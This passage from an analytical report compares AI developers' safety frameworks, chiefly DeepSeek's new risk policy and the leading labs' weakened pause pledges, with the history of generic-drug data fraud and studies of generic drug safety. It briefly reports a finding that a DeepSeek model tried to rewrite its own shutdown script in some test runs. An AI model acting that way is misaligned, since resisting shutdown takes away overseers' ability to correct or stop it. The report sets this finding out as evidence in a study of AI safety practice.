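| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

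A model can be rated L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. Approval to run a model on DeepSeek's own website doesn't cover releasing its weights. DeepSeek will test all four areas in every model it plans to open, without the filters that run on its servers (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

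This is a real safety framework, and it addresses the most important weakness in a company that publishes weights. DeepSeek had no such framework before. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek introduced it because more and more research suggests frontier models may already be able to cause harm on a systemic scale.

The policy leaves much to DeepSeek's discretion. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Each future release will include a statement of which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when it sees fit. DeepSeek says it will keep the staff who evaluate models separate from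 those who manage releases, but the committee that makes the decision includes people with a commercial interest in the outcome.

The tiers also depend on what competitors have released. If the best open-weight model scores 40 on a scale of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 60, a new DeepSeek model at 45 falls in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot publishes an open-weight model at 50 the week before, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 and can be released under standard procedures. This makes some sense if the weaker model adds little danger, but a follower that uses such a rule inherits the standards of its least careful competitor. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could also make very dangerous abilities openly available without any single release looking like a large increase in risk.

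The strictest tier will soon matter if followers keep catching up. GLM-5.3's results at developing cyberattacks were close to those of Anthropic's Mythos, so a similar model from DeepSeek might well count as L3 for hacking. DeepSeek would then have to show a safety margin or withhold the weights, and withholding them would conflict with its practice of open releases, which it is known for.

A new framework alone would not move DeepSeek far up the index. Safety frameworks are one of six areas, so even a grade as good as Anthropic's B- would raise DeepSeek's overall score by at most 0.45, to 0.92, about level with Z.ai. Most of the shortfall is in testing, governance and openness about results, where the policy has not yet produced anything outsiders can examine.

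DeepSeek's finances changed shortly before its policy did. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that in October the company was raising at least $12 billion, with backing from Tencent. DeepSeek may therefore no longer count as a developer with little money.

The order of events fits the cost explanation, since the money came before the policy. It also fits the argument about reputation, because a firm now worth many billions has more to lose from a disaster than it did a year earlier. Outside criticism may also have contributed. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of test runs without DeepSeek's filters and 12% with them. DeepSeek's policy draws its categories of red lines partly from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI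 Laboratory.

DeepSeek's next few releases will be a better test of the cost explanation than any comparison between companies, because its country, openness and management will stay much the same while its budget grows. A shortage of money was probably part of the problem if DeepSeek starts publishing hacking and biology test results on launch day, and probably wasn't if it publishes little more than the required statement.

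Z.ai has not gone as far. It released GLM-5.3 with filters, monitoring and a published score for building attacks, which is more than most Chinese releases include. But the company told the Future of Life Institute that it had no official safety framework, and it published GLM-5.3's weights even though the model's safeguards were weak.

### The leaders' retreat

According to the Future of Life Institute, the leaders Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had committed to pausing whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises only to consider a pause, and the decision now depends partly on competitors' behaviour. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor doesn't apply similar ones, and its executives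 can overrule the group that advises them on safety. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

This complicates comparing followers with leaders. If the leaders relax their standards, the followers will look better even if they change nothing. The grades have not converged in this way so far. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades from the previous edition and OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C, but Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek also fell.

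The new clauses also give followers some influence over how careful the leaders are. A leader may loosen its rules when a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, and a fast follower with an open-weight model is an obvious candidate. This resembles the racing models, in which a leader with a shorter lead is less cautious. But the leaders compete most closely with one another, so a release by one of them could just as easily allow the others to loosen their rules.

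More recently, however, two leaders have delayed training for safety reasons. 刘 reports that OpenAI said on 18 November 2026 that it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. The index includes neither step because it uses evidence only up to June.

A postponement like Anthropic's is the sort of safety measure a low-cost follower would find hardest to copy. Writing a framework and publishing results cost little, but a two-month delay means paying for two months of salaries and rented chips with no new model to sell. A company with billions in the bank can afford that, but one that needs its next release to win customers or investors has a strong reason to stay on schedule. A tight budget may therefore begin to matter when a model becomes dangerous enough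 to justify a delay.

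## How did generic drug makers cheat on quality, and how were they caught?

A generic drug maker has to give the FDA evidence about its copy of a drug before selling it, whereas an AI developer can release a model without publishing any safety results. But the drug maker produces this evidence itself or pays a laboratory to do so, and some makers invented it. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generics office for ten years, said the system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant", according to Eban's *Dirty medicine* (2013).

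### Bribes and borrowed capsules in 1989

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 set off a rush among drug makers to get generic copies approved. In July 1989, FDA commissioner Frank Young told a House subcommittee that many generic companies had put "tremendous pressure" on the agency's reviewers, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Drug Bureau Chief Defends FDA on Payoffs* (1989) reports. By then, three reviewers had either pleaded guilty to taking bribes or been charged. Par Pharmaceutical and its subsidiary Quad pleaded guilty to offering FDA chemists bribes for faster approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems*.

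A bribe could speed up an application, but the generic drug still had to pass a bioequivalence test. Bolar and Vitarine cheated on this test for their copies of SmithKline's blood-pressure drug Dyazide. Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), which draws on a former FDA official's memories, describes Dyazide as difficult to manufacture. Bolar emptied SmithKline's capsules into its own shells and sent those for testing, so the laboratory compared Dyazide with itself. Vitarine also submitted SmithKline's drug as its own. The laboratory's measurements could be accurate even though the companies had lied about what the capsules contained.

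In 1982 PharmaKinetics, a laboratory that tested drugs for Bolar, sent the company a letter questioning the identity of one of its products. Bolar then supplied tablets that looked legitimate, testing went ahead and the FDA approved the drug. The FDA discovered the letter only during its later fraud investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. If the laboratory's suspicion was right, Bolar was switching samples two years before the Hatch-Waxman Act, so the rush that followed the act can't fully explain the cheating.

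Mylan, a competing generic maker, helped to expose the bribery. It suspected that FDA reviewers were favouring its rivals and hired private detectives, who found evidence of gifts in a reviewer's household rubbish. Mylan took its complaints to Congress, where John Dingell's subcommittee investigated.

Some companies swapped drug samples to deceive FDA investigators. Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch* reports that on 6 July 1989 an FDA investigator asked Par for a sample from a drug's original test batch and received one from current production. Bolar executives switched samples of generic Dyazide at PharmaKinetics just before an FDA visit in June. A PharmaKinetics executive later pleaded guilty to letting them do it, according to Pink Sheet's *Bolar Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted for Conspiring to Fix Generic Dyazide Prices*.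 Inspectors can analyse stored samples to find out what a laboratory really tested, so these companies had good reason to swap them.

The FDA examined 12 generic makers during the investigation and found irregularities at ten. The other two had very little production.

### How to falsify a laboratory record

Later frauds relied more on altering records. Many of these records come from chromatography, a method for measuring what a sample contains. An analyst dissolves a tablet and pumps some of the solution through a narrow tube packed with fine particles. The substances travel at different speeds, so they come out at different times, and a detector measures how much is coming out at each moment. The resulting graph, called a chromatogram, has a peak for each substance.

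The area under a peak is proportional to the amount of the substance. If a reference solution containing 100 mg of the active ingredient gives an area of 2,000 and a tablet gives 1,880, the tablet contains 94 mg. Extra peaks show impurities, including those that form as the drug breaks down.

Suppose a tablet must contain at least 95 mg of the drug and a test finds less. An honest laboratory investigates why, but a dishonest one can repeat the test until it passes, then report the pass and delete the failures. If the batch really averages 94 mg and measurements have a standard deviation of 1 mg, a single test has a 16% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of five tests passes is 58%. *Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur* (2026), by a former employee of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, quotes an FDA warning letter that criticised the company for discarding a failing result and replacing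 it with another result.

An analyst can also shrink an impurity's peak by changing where the software starts measuring it, save a copy of a good batch's file under another batch's name, or enter a false date.

Such changes show up in the audit trail, a log that the laboratory's software writes automatically whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a result. It records who did it, when, and what the old value was. Analysts should not be able to edit the log or turn it off. If it shows six runs and the report contains one, the laboratory has to explain the other five. If a report gives a test date of March but the log shows that the instrument ran the test in July, someone has backdated it.

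Some laboratories run without audit trails. At Semler Research, an Indian testing company, FDA inspectors found in 2015 that three instruments had no audit trail running and that analysts could delete, copy and rename raw data. They also found torn and crumpled worksheets in a pile of trash, according to Redica Systems' *The Semler Complaint Against the FDA* (2018). But even a perfect audit trail would not have exposed Bolar, because it would have recorded genuine measurements of another company's drug.

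### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker in 2004. That year its new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Thakur to check the company's data, product by product. Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) had just found identical results for different patients at a laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs.

Thakur's team compared Ranbaxy's records with what the company had told regulators. According to Eban, they found that Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. For many countries, it had submitted made-up data or data from other products. The team also heard that staff had forged and backdated a written procedure, then left it overnight in a steam room to make it look old. Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy its owners* (2013) reports that in late 2004 Kumar told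 a board subcommittee that Ranbaxy had falsified data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries.

Thakur went to the FDA in 2005. The following February, its inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India and found serious problems with the stability tests, which determine how long a drug keeps. A company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them after, for example, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The inspectors found hundreds of samples in refrigerators, with no record of how long they had been there. Drugs usually break down more slowly in the cold, so tests on refrigerated samples could make a product seem to last longer than it does.

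In a letter to Ranbaxy, the FDA (2009) described the company's own audit of 171 reports on samples that had been in the refrigerators. All 171 reports gave wrong test dates, and the audit found 122 cases of wrong test results. For some drugs, Ranbaxy had run tests that were supposed to be months apart on the same day or within a few days. It corrected the dates for two drugs in August 2006, then submitted the false ones again in its annual reports. Factory records also carried the signatures of employees who were absent that day.

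False records don't prove that the drugs were bad. Ranbaxy's audit concluded that all the refrigerated samples it checked met their specifications. But for another product, correcting the data changed an impurity test result from a pass to a failure. When the dates and storage conditions are wrong, nobody can tell which batches would have passed an honest test.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million. Of this, $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, and $350 million settled civil claims, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors charged no executives. Thakur received more than $48 million as a whistleblower.

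Ranbaxy admitted running stability tests on the wrong dates and keeping samples in refrigerators without telling the FDA, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* describes. The evidence is weaker for the claim that it also used brand-name drugs in place of its own in bioequivalence tests, which comes from company scientists who spoke to Thakur's team and from former employees. One former official disputes part of Thakur's account and says managers ordered the investigation because they had not known about the misconduct.

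Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's American office, became suspicious without seeing any laboratory records. Eban reports that the blood concentration graphs for two drugs exactly matched those of the originals. Real measurements vary between tests, so an exact match suggests that someone copied the data or tested the original twice.

### Contract laboratories

Drug makers often pay contract research organisations to run their bioequivalence studies. If one of these laboratories cheats, the results can affect hundreds of products from companies that may know nothing about it.

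In May 2012 a former employee of GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad emailed several regulators to say that the company switched blood samples to make studies succeed. *Bioequivalence Trials under Scrutiny* (Hattemer-Apostel, 2022) reports that American, French, Austrian and WHO inspectors visited together the next month. The French inspectors judged the allegation highly credible for one trial but saw no similar pattern in 17 others. They returned in 2014, examined nine trials, and found falsified electrocardiograms (recordings of volunteers' heartbeats) in all nine.

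The manipulation had gone on for at least five years, according to the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences* (2015). The agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines. It allowed about 300 others to stay on sale because the companies had other evidence to support them.

WHO inspectors found signs of a more elaborate method at Semler in 2015. They suspected that staff analysed the first volunteers' samples, saw that the study was likely to fail, and then manipulated the remaining samples so that the average would pass.

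An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a copy delivers 30% more of the drug than the original, so it should fail the test. In the first 12 of 24 volunteers, the ratio of copy to original is 1.3. The laboratory then swaps the labels on the other 12 volunteers' samples, which turns their ratios into 1/1.3, or 0.77. Researchers average the ratios on a logarithmic scale, where 1.3 and 0.77 cancel out, so the reported average is 1. If nothing else varied between volunteers, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 91% to 110%, within the permitted 80% to 125%.

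The swap leaves a pattern that an inspector can find by analysing the first and second halves of the study group separately. The FDA asked Panexcell, another Indian laboratory, to do this for a study of 24 people. The copy's peak concentration tended to be higher than the original's in the first 12 volunteers and lower in the last 12. Several pairs of volunteers also had almost identical blood concentrations over time, which suggests the laboratory had used one person's sample twice.

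At Semler the FDA also found a spreadsheet that listed sample swaps. In one entry, a sample volunteer 10 gave after taking the original drug was to be replaced with one volunteer 41 gave after taking the copy. Semler said in a lawsuit that someone had planted the spreadsheet and that an independent audit had found no manipulation, according to RAPS's *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet*. A court dismissed the suit in 2018. The FDA also based its conclusion on nearly identical results from volunteers whose samples had apparently been switched. WHO reported manipulation in at least five studies. European regulators recommended suspending almost 300 drugs.

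The evidence against Synapse Labs, in Pune, is less direct. Spanish inspectors found overlapping blood results in more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018, and weak data controls. Drug companies replied that volunteers of the same race, or from the same family, might process a drug similarly. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024) rejects this explanation because even relatives would not have exactly the same blood levels over time. The agency did not prove that anyone had invented data, but Synapse could not rule it out. Regulators reviewed over 400 medicines, and the European Commission suspended many of them in May 2024.

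The agency reported no evidence of harm from the medicines in any of these three cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but a drug that works slightly less well is hard to spot among patients who are already ill. In the Synapse case, the agency said that routine reports of side effects may not reveal such a problem and can't replace a bioequivalence study.

### Makers of original drugs

Companies that invent drugs have also broken the rules. GlaxoSmithKline's factory at Cidra, in Puerto Rico, made products including the antidepressant Paxil CR and the diabetes drug Avandamet. The factory had problems with contamination and incorrect doses, and it sometimes put different drugs in the same bottle. Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager sent to help fix the plant in 2002, reported the problems internally, lost her job in 2003 and then sued as a whistleblower. In 2010 a GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary pleaded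 guilty to charges over adulterated drugs, and the company agreed to pay $750 million, 50% more than Ranbaxy.

Cidra was mainly a case of bad manufacturing, while the Novartis case involved false data. Novartis's subsidiary AveXis developed Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in infants, and priced it at about $2.1 million per patient. In March 2019, AveXis learned that someone had manipulated data from tests of the product's strength in mice. The FDA approved Zolgensma in May, but the company did not tell the agency about the manipulation until late June. The FDA kept the treatment on the market because the false data were a small part of the evidence and did not come from the trials in children.

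Neither case is as extensive as Ranbaxy's fraud, and two examples are too few to show whether companies that invent drugs cheat less often than those that copy them. But they show that high prices and well-funded quality departments don't guarantee honest data or clean factories.

### Who noticed, and who didn't

| Case | Who exposed it | How long it lasted | What earlier oversight found |
|---|---|---|---|
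| Vitarine, Bolar and Par | A competitor, Congress and federal investigators | Possibly from 1982 to 1989 | The FDA approved the drugs |
| Ranbaxy | An employee | At least 2004 to 2009; Brazilian data from 2000 also in doubt | The FDA approved many of its drugs |
| GVK | A former employee, then French inspectors | At least five years | Signs of switching in one trial, but not in 17 others |
| Semler | WHO and FDA inspectors | Unclear; at least five studies | No formal FDA objections in 2013 or 2014 |
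| Synapse | Spanish inspectors | 2013 to 2018, if the data were false | Inspectors found it compliant, according to drug companies |
| Cidra | FDA inspectors and an employee | About 2001 to 2005 | The FDA had already warned the company |
| Zolgensma | The company, after approval | Over three months between discovery and disclosure | The FDA approved the treatment |

Routine checks missed most of these frauds, sometimes repeatedly. Hattemer-Apostel argues that ordinary inspections won't find switched samples unless inspectors know what to look for and can examine the laboratory's computers. One of the four FDA inspectors who found the evidence at Semler in 2015 had also taken part in the 2014 inspection that led to no objections. The 2015 team arrived before working hours, told staff not to fetch documents until asked, and searched the computers. Redica Systems suspects a whistleblower had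 told the inspectors where to look, but has no direct evidence.

Regulators also missed warnings because they treated each case separately. European inspectors found manipulated data at Synchron, another Indian laboratory, in 2005 and again in 2009. They rejected the affected studies but regarded both cases as isolated. After inspecting Synchron in 2019, the FDA concluded that the laboratory had created false data. In 2022, European regulators recommended suspending about 100 medicines.

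The table understates how well routine inspections work, because frauds that inspectors stop early rarely become famous. We can't use it to estimate what share of frauds inspectors catch, or to conclude that Indian laboratories are unusually dishonest. Hattemer-Apostel chose the Indian cases because regulators had published information about them, and warns against treating the problem as peculiar to India.

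### Did low costs cause the fraud?

The Dyazide case doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the cost explanation, in which competition drives prices so low that companies can't afford honest testing. According to the Department of Justice, a grand jury indicted Bolar and Vitarine for fixing the price of generic Dyazide from as early as February 1988 until April 1989. If the charge was right, the companies were keeping prices above the competitive level while selling drugs they had got approved by fraud.

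In Klein and Leffler's theory, extra profit should keep a company honest because it has more to lose. But the company in their theory could earn that profit honestly, while Bolar and Vitarine may not have been able to make a copy of Dyazide that would pass. A company in that position gains the whole value of the approval by cheating, which is much more than the cost of a test, so a larger profit makes fraud more attractive.

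Ranbaxy also had a strong financial incentive to file first. Under American law, the first company to challenge a patent successfully gets six months to sell the only generic copy. Eban reports that it could charge up to 80% of the original's price during those months, and that the price then fell to about 5% as others entered. At the same sales volume, six months at 80% brings in as much revenue as eight years at 5%. Ranbaxy earned $600 million in its first six months of selling generic Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. Former employees said that it skipped the medium-sized test batches the FDA required and used data from small research batches instead. This saved the cost of the batches, but it also got applications in sooner, which was worth far more if it made Ranbaxy first.

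A company official told Thakur that Ranbaxy took the greatest liberties in countries where regulation was weakest and discovery least likely, though the official later disputed Thakur's account. The same managers were making the decisions everywhere, so the difference between countries is evidence that the chance of getting caught matters. But countries with weak regulators may also pay less for drugs, which could also explain the difference.

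Cost probably contributed. Ranbaxy's scientists told Thakur's team that managers had ordered them to use cheaper, lower-quality ingredients. In his 2026 testimony, Thakur argues that large American buyers have pushed prices so low that manufacturers cut back on quality. He cites a study that found many top-selling generics cost pharmacies less than $1.50 for a month's supply. Low prices could easily explain why a company puts off repairing equipment or employs too few inspectors. They don't explain as well why companies switched capsules or invented test results, since companies also did this when a successful application was worth a fortune.

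## Are cheaper generic drugs less safe on average?

The fraud cases involve some drug makers, so they don't show how often generic drugs in general harm patients or fail to work. The FDA can't supply a rate either, because it tests generics only sporadically and relies on companies to test their own products, according to *How the FDA Relies on Trust Over Testing for 90% of Prescriptions* (2026). Researchers have used blood tests, insurance records, recalls and reports of side effects to make three comparisons, which people often confuse.

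| Comparison | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generic and original | Whether copying lowers quality | Little or no difference on average |
| Indian-made and American-made generic | Whether the place of manufacture matters | More reports of serious harm for Indian-made drugs |
| Older and newer generic | Whether falling prices lower quality | The gap between the countries comes from older drugs |

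Comparing generics with the original drugs is the best test of whether imitation itself affects safety. A drug's age is more relevant to whether low cost affects safety, because generics usually get cheaper over time.

### Generics and originals

Approved generics deliver almost the same amount of drug to the body as the originals. In *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs*, Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009) collected 2,070 bioequivalence studies of generics the FDA approved from 1996 to 2007. On average, total exposure to the drug differed from the original's by 3.56% and peak concentration by 4.35%. In nearly 98% of the studies, total exposure differed by less than 10%.

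The approval rule partly guarantees this result. Davit and colleagues counted only studies that passed, and a copy that differs from the original by more than 12% or 13% on average is unlikely to pass. Until July 2009, companies didn't have to send the FDA their failed studies. The results also don't cover later batches.

It is harder to find out whether patients do as well on generics, because expectations affect how people respond to a pill. *Comparative effectiveness of generic and brand-name medication use* (Desai, Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which patients took a branded tablet with no active ingredient. Some then switched to a "generic" tablet of a different colour, also with no active ingredient. Those who switched had a smaller fall in blood pressure and more side effects than those who stayed on the branded tablet.

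Desai and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing ordinary generics with authorised generics, which are the original product sold as a generic. Patients in both groups believe they are taking a generic, so distrust should affect them equally. The researchers used American insurance records from 2003 to 2015 to match about 2.3 million pairs of patients on eight drugs. For blood pressure drugs they counted heart attacks, strokes and operations to reopen arteries, and for antidepressants they counted psychiatric hospital stays. Outcomes were similar in 12 of 16 comparisons. Ordinary generics did better in three and authorised generics in one.

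A direct comparison with branded drugs would have been misleading. Patients who started generic versions of two antidepressants had 5% and 7% higher rates of psychiatric hospital stays than patients who started the branded versions. Patients who started authorised generics, which are identical to the branded pills, also had higher rates, by about 6% and 11%. The difference therefore probably came from patients' expectations or from other differences between the groups.

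Reviews that combine many studies mostly find little difference between generics and the original drugs. In trials of heart drugs published by 2008, the pooled difference was close to zero. The newest review, *Can Generic Medications Be a Safe and Effective Alternative to Brand-Name Drugs* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), covers 87 studies of heart drugs. It gives a risk ratio of 1.02 for major events such as heart attacks and strokes, where 1 means no difference, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.90 to 1.15. Generic statins, which lower cholesterol, did worse than the originals on major events, with a ratio of 1.13. Generic calcium channel blockers, which lower blood pressure, did better on other side effects, with a ratio of 0.90. Another review, *Clinical Equivalence between Generic Versus Branded Antibiotics*, found no difference in cures or deaths.

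Many of the studies in these reviews are weak. Drug companies funded 41 of the 87 studies in Luo's review, though the results for major events did not differ significantly by funding source. *Generic versus brand-name drugs used in cardiovascular diseases*, an earlier review, notes that many trials used healthy volunteers and that very few both counted serious outcomes and followed patients for more than three months. Most of the antibiotic studies had a high risk of bias.

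The reviews and Desai's much larger study are together good evidence that copying a drug doesn't usually make it less safe. But a bad manufacturer may not show up in an average over all of them. Suppose a tenth of a generic's prescriptions come from a factory whose version raises hospital admissions by 50%. Admissions among all patients on the generic would rise by only 5%, which is no larger than the differences Desai and colleagues attribute to expectations or other differences between patients.

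Defects in a generic drug can go unconfirmed for years, as happened with tacrolimus, which stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. In *Poisoned Pills*, Clark-Joseph (2026) told a Senate committee that the FDA took 11 years, after many complaints, to complete a clinical study that found a generic version was not bioequivalent to the original. Clark-Joseph co-founded Valisure, a drug-testing company, and says it reached effectively the same conclusion within weeks by testing how fast the pills dissolved.

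Desai's direct comparison of generics with branded drugs also covers only the two years before and two years after the original lost exclusivity. A generic's price has had little time to fall by then, so the comparison can't show what happens after a decade of competition.

### Indian and American factories

The main evidence that some generics are less safe than others comes from *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had trouble comparing factories because the FDA treats the place of manufacture as confidential. Noh and colleagues identified the factories from codes in a database of drug labels. They then linked the factories to the FDA's database of adverse events, which are harms that patients, doctors or companies report after someone takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused them.

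The study covers 2,443 generics on sale in the United States between 2009 and 2018. Factories in emerging economies made 1,284 of them and factories in advanced economies made 1,159. According to IBJ's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India*, India made 93% of the generics from emerging economies and the United States made 81% of those from advanced economies.

Noh and colleagues compared only drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form (such as a tablet or capsule) and route into the body (such as by mouth or injection). Otherwise, drugs from a country that makes a lot of blood thinners would look more dangerous than drugs from one that makes skin creams. They counted only adverse events with the most serious outcomes, including hospitalisation, disability and death.

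After the researchers adjusted for sales volume and other factors, the Indian-made drugs had 54% more reports of serious adverse events than their American-made equivalents. *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks* describes the 54% as the gap between emerging and advanced economies as a whole, but the Kelley School of Business, where one of the researchers works, says the Indian data fully explain the result.

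The whole difference comes from generics that had been on the market for several years, so the gap among those drugs is probably larger than 54%. But the study compares generics with other generics, so it is not evidence that generics are less safe than brand-name drugs. The percentage also doesn't show how likely a patient is to be harmed, because an event can be 54% more common and still be rare.

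Laboratory tests from the same period are more reassuring. By the end of 2015, the FDA had collected 252 samples of drugs that are difficult to make, including 217 generics. Indian factories made 36% of the products. Every sample contained an acceptable amount of the active ingredient and dissolved as it should. Generics dissolved less consistently than originals, but this was true of some American-made generics as well as Indian ones. However, the FDA took most of the samples directly from manufacturers or from imports, and these tests didn't cover contaminants.

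Valisure, which does test for contaminants, has found more problems. Clark-Joseph reports that in tests of 25 drugs from 359 suppliers, 72% of the suppliers earned the company's best rating and 15% its worst. Reasons for poor ratings included arsenic, lead, and pills that dissolved too quickly or too slowly. On average, certain drugs from India and China contained more contaminants than the same drugs from the United States. Valisure sells drug testing, so it benefits when buyers worry about quality, and a poor rating doesn't necessarily mean a drug is illegal. But the FDA's tests could not have found lead or arsenic, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

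### The dispute over adverse event reports

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 leading drug makers, called the Noh study "ill-researched". According to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics* (2025), the alliance objected that adverse event reports can't prove a drug caused harm. Several people may report the same event, and the database doesn't record how many patients took each drug. The alliance also argued that the reports mostly reflect the properties of the active ingredient, wherever the drug is made.

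The study's design addresses some of these objections. The drugs in each comparison had the same active ingredient, so that ingredient's usual side effects should not produce a gap between countries. Adjusting for sales volume partly makes up for not knowing how many patients took each drug. Duplicate reports could explain the gap only if Indian-made drugs had more of them.

Reporting bias is a more serious problem. George Ball, who co-wrote the study, defended the data before the Senate in 2025. In *Prescription for Trouble* (Ball, 2025), he concedes that the reports are imperfect but argues that the errors should be random, and that random errors would have hidden a difference between the countries. This is correct if the errors are random. But Desai and colleagues point out that many adverse events never reach the database, so a small difference in reporting habits could greatly distort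 the comparison. Suppose people report 10% of the serious events that follow American-made drugs and 15.4% of those that follow Indian-made ones. The database would then show a 54% gap even if the drugs were equally safe.

Such a difference in reporting is possible. Drug makers submit many of the reports, so a company that collects complaints carefully may look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Patients who distrust Indian drugs may also be quicker to blame them. The alliance says in Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards, quality not region-dependent* that packs must carry the factory's full address, except for some drugs sold without a prescription. If so, patients can find out where a drug was made more easily than the researchers claim, and have more opportunity to act on their prejudices. But to produce the pattern in the study, a reporting bias would have to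 affect older drugs and not newer ones, so it is less likely to explain the whole gap.

The alliance also notes that companies must file all adverse events for a drug under the same approval number, whichever factory made it. Stephen Byrn, a professor of medicinal chemistry at Purdue University, told IBJ that an Indian company might be able to make a drug at ten sites and move production between them. Some reports may therefore count against the wrong factory. Such mistakes would tend to make a real gap look smaller, unless they were more common for one country's drugs.

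Thakur, the former Ranbaxy employee, defended the study to ThePrint. He said that doctors and nurses record a patient's history and other medicines, and that companies often assess whether their drug caused the event. He also argued that if the reports are good enough to trigger recalls, they are good enough for research. That last argument is weak because a group of alarming reports can justify an investigation without reliably measuring how often harm occurs.

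The data may also be out of date. Thakur describes the period of the study as one of the worst for Indian drug makers, when many factories failed FDA inspections. The alliance says that 23% of inspections of Indian companies ended in the FDA's worst grade in 2014, but only 11% did in 2024, compared with 14% worldwide. This suggests that Indian factories have improved, but the FDA has usually announced its inspections there in advance, so the grades may be too favourable.

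The FDA's general position is that approved generics have the same quality as branded drugs. Its *FYs 2013 - 2017 Regulatory Science Report* explains that harm after taking a generic is hard to interpret because it may come from the original drug's known side effects, permitted differences in formulation or manufacturing, or the patient's perception of generics. ScienceAlert reports that Noh and colleagues want the FDA to investigate the causes itself because it has much more detailed data than outside researchers. Their study is a good reason for the FDA to look closely at Indian factories that make old drugs, but 54% is not a reliable estimate of how much extra harm those drugs cause.

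### Do low prices lower quality?

Ball traces the gap to falling prices. As more companies sell the same drug, each earns less on it. Buyers assume that all versions are equally good and, as in Akerlof's market for used cars, can't check, so they choose the cheapest. A company can't change the active ingredient, but it can hire less experienced staff, put off replacing equipment or switch to a cheaper supplier. The manufacturing rules allow this. For example, they require a company to train its employees but don't specify a method or level of rigour (Roddel, 2018, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry*).

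Noh and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They used a drug's age as a proxy for pressure to cut costs, and did not observe what changed inside the factories. American factories making the same old drugs also face falling prices, so price pressure alone can't explain why Indian-made versions did worse. It would have to combine with a difference between the countries, such as weaker oversight of Indian factories.

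The Indian alliance rejects any link between low cost and low quality. It attributes India's low costs to large automated factories, cheaper labour and companies that make their own active ingredients. These all save money without making a drug worse. But they apply to Indian drugs in general, so they don't explain why only the older ones had more adverse events.

Recalls provide separate evidence about competition. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) examined 939 recalls by 64 companies from 2002 to 2014 and measured competition using the FDA's list of approved drugs. In economic theory, companies compete on quality when a regulator fixes prices, but when companies set their own prices, more competition can either raise or lower quality.

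More competition was associated with more recalls for serious defects, which could kill patients or cause them temporary harm, but fewer recalls for minor problems such as small labelling errors. Managers have little choice about recalls for serious defects and more discretion over minor ones. Ball and colleagues suggest that competition leads companies to relax their manufacturing standards, and Roddel adds that managers may be tempted to ignore the minor defects.

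A count of total recalls could miss this pattern. If competition raised a company's serious recalls from 10 to 13 and cut its minor ones from 10 to 7, the total would stay at 20 even though its drugs had become more dangerous. The study is evidence only of an association, because markets with many competitors may differ from other markets in ways that also affect recalls. It also doesn't show that a generic is more likely than an original to be defective when both face the same competition.

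If low prices lowered quality directly, the cheapest version of a drug would tend to be the worst. Clark-Joseph reports no correlation between price and quality in Valisure's tests. Gabel, Martus and Heide tested this in poorer countries, where bad drugs are more common (*Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers*, 2024). They bought 711 samples of 18 medicines in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria, then measured how much active ingredient each sample contained and, in most cases, how well it dissolved.

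| Type of medicine | Typical price, compared with the last row | Substandard |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3 times as high | 0% |
| Generics from countries with strict regulators | Twice as high | 0% |
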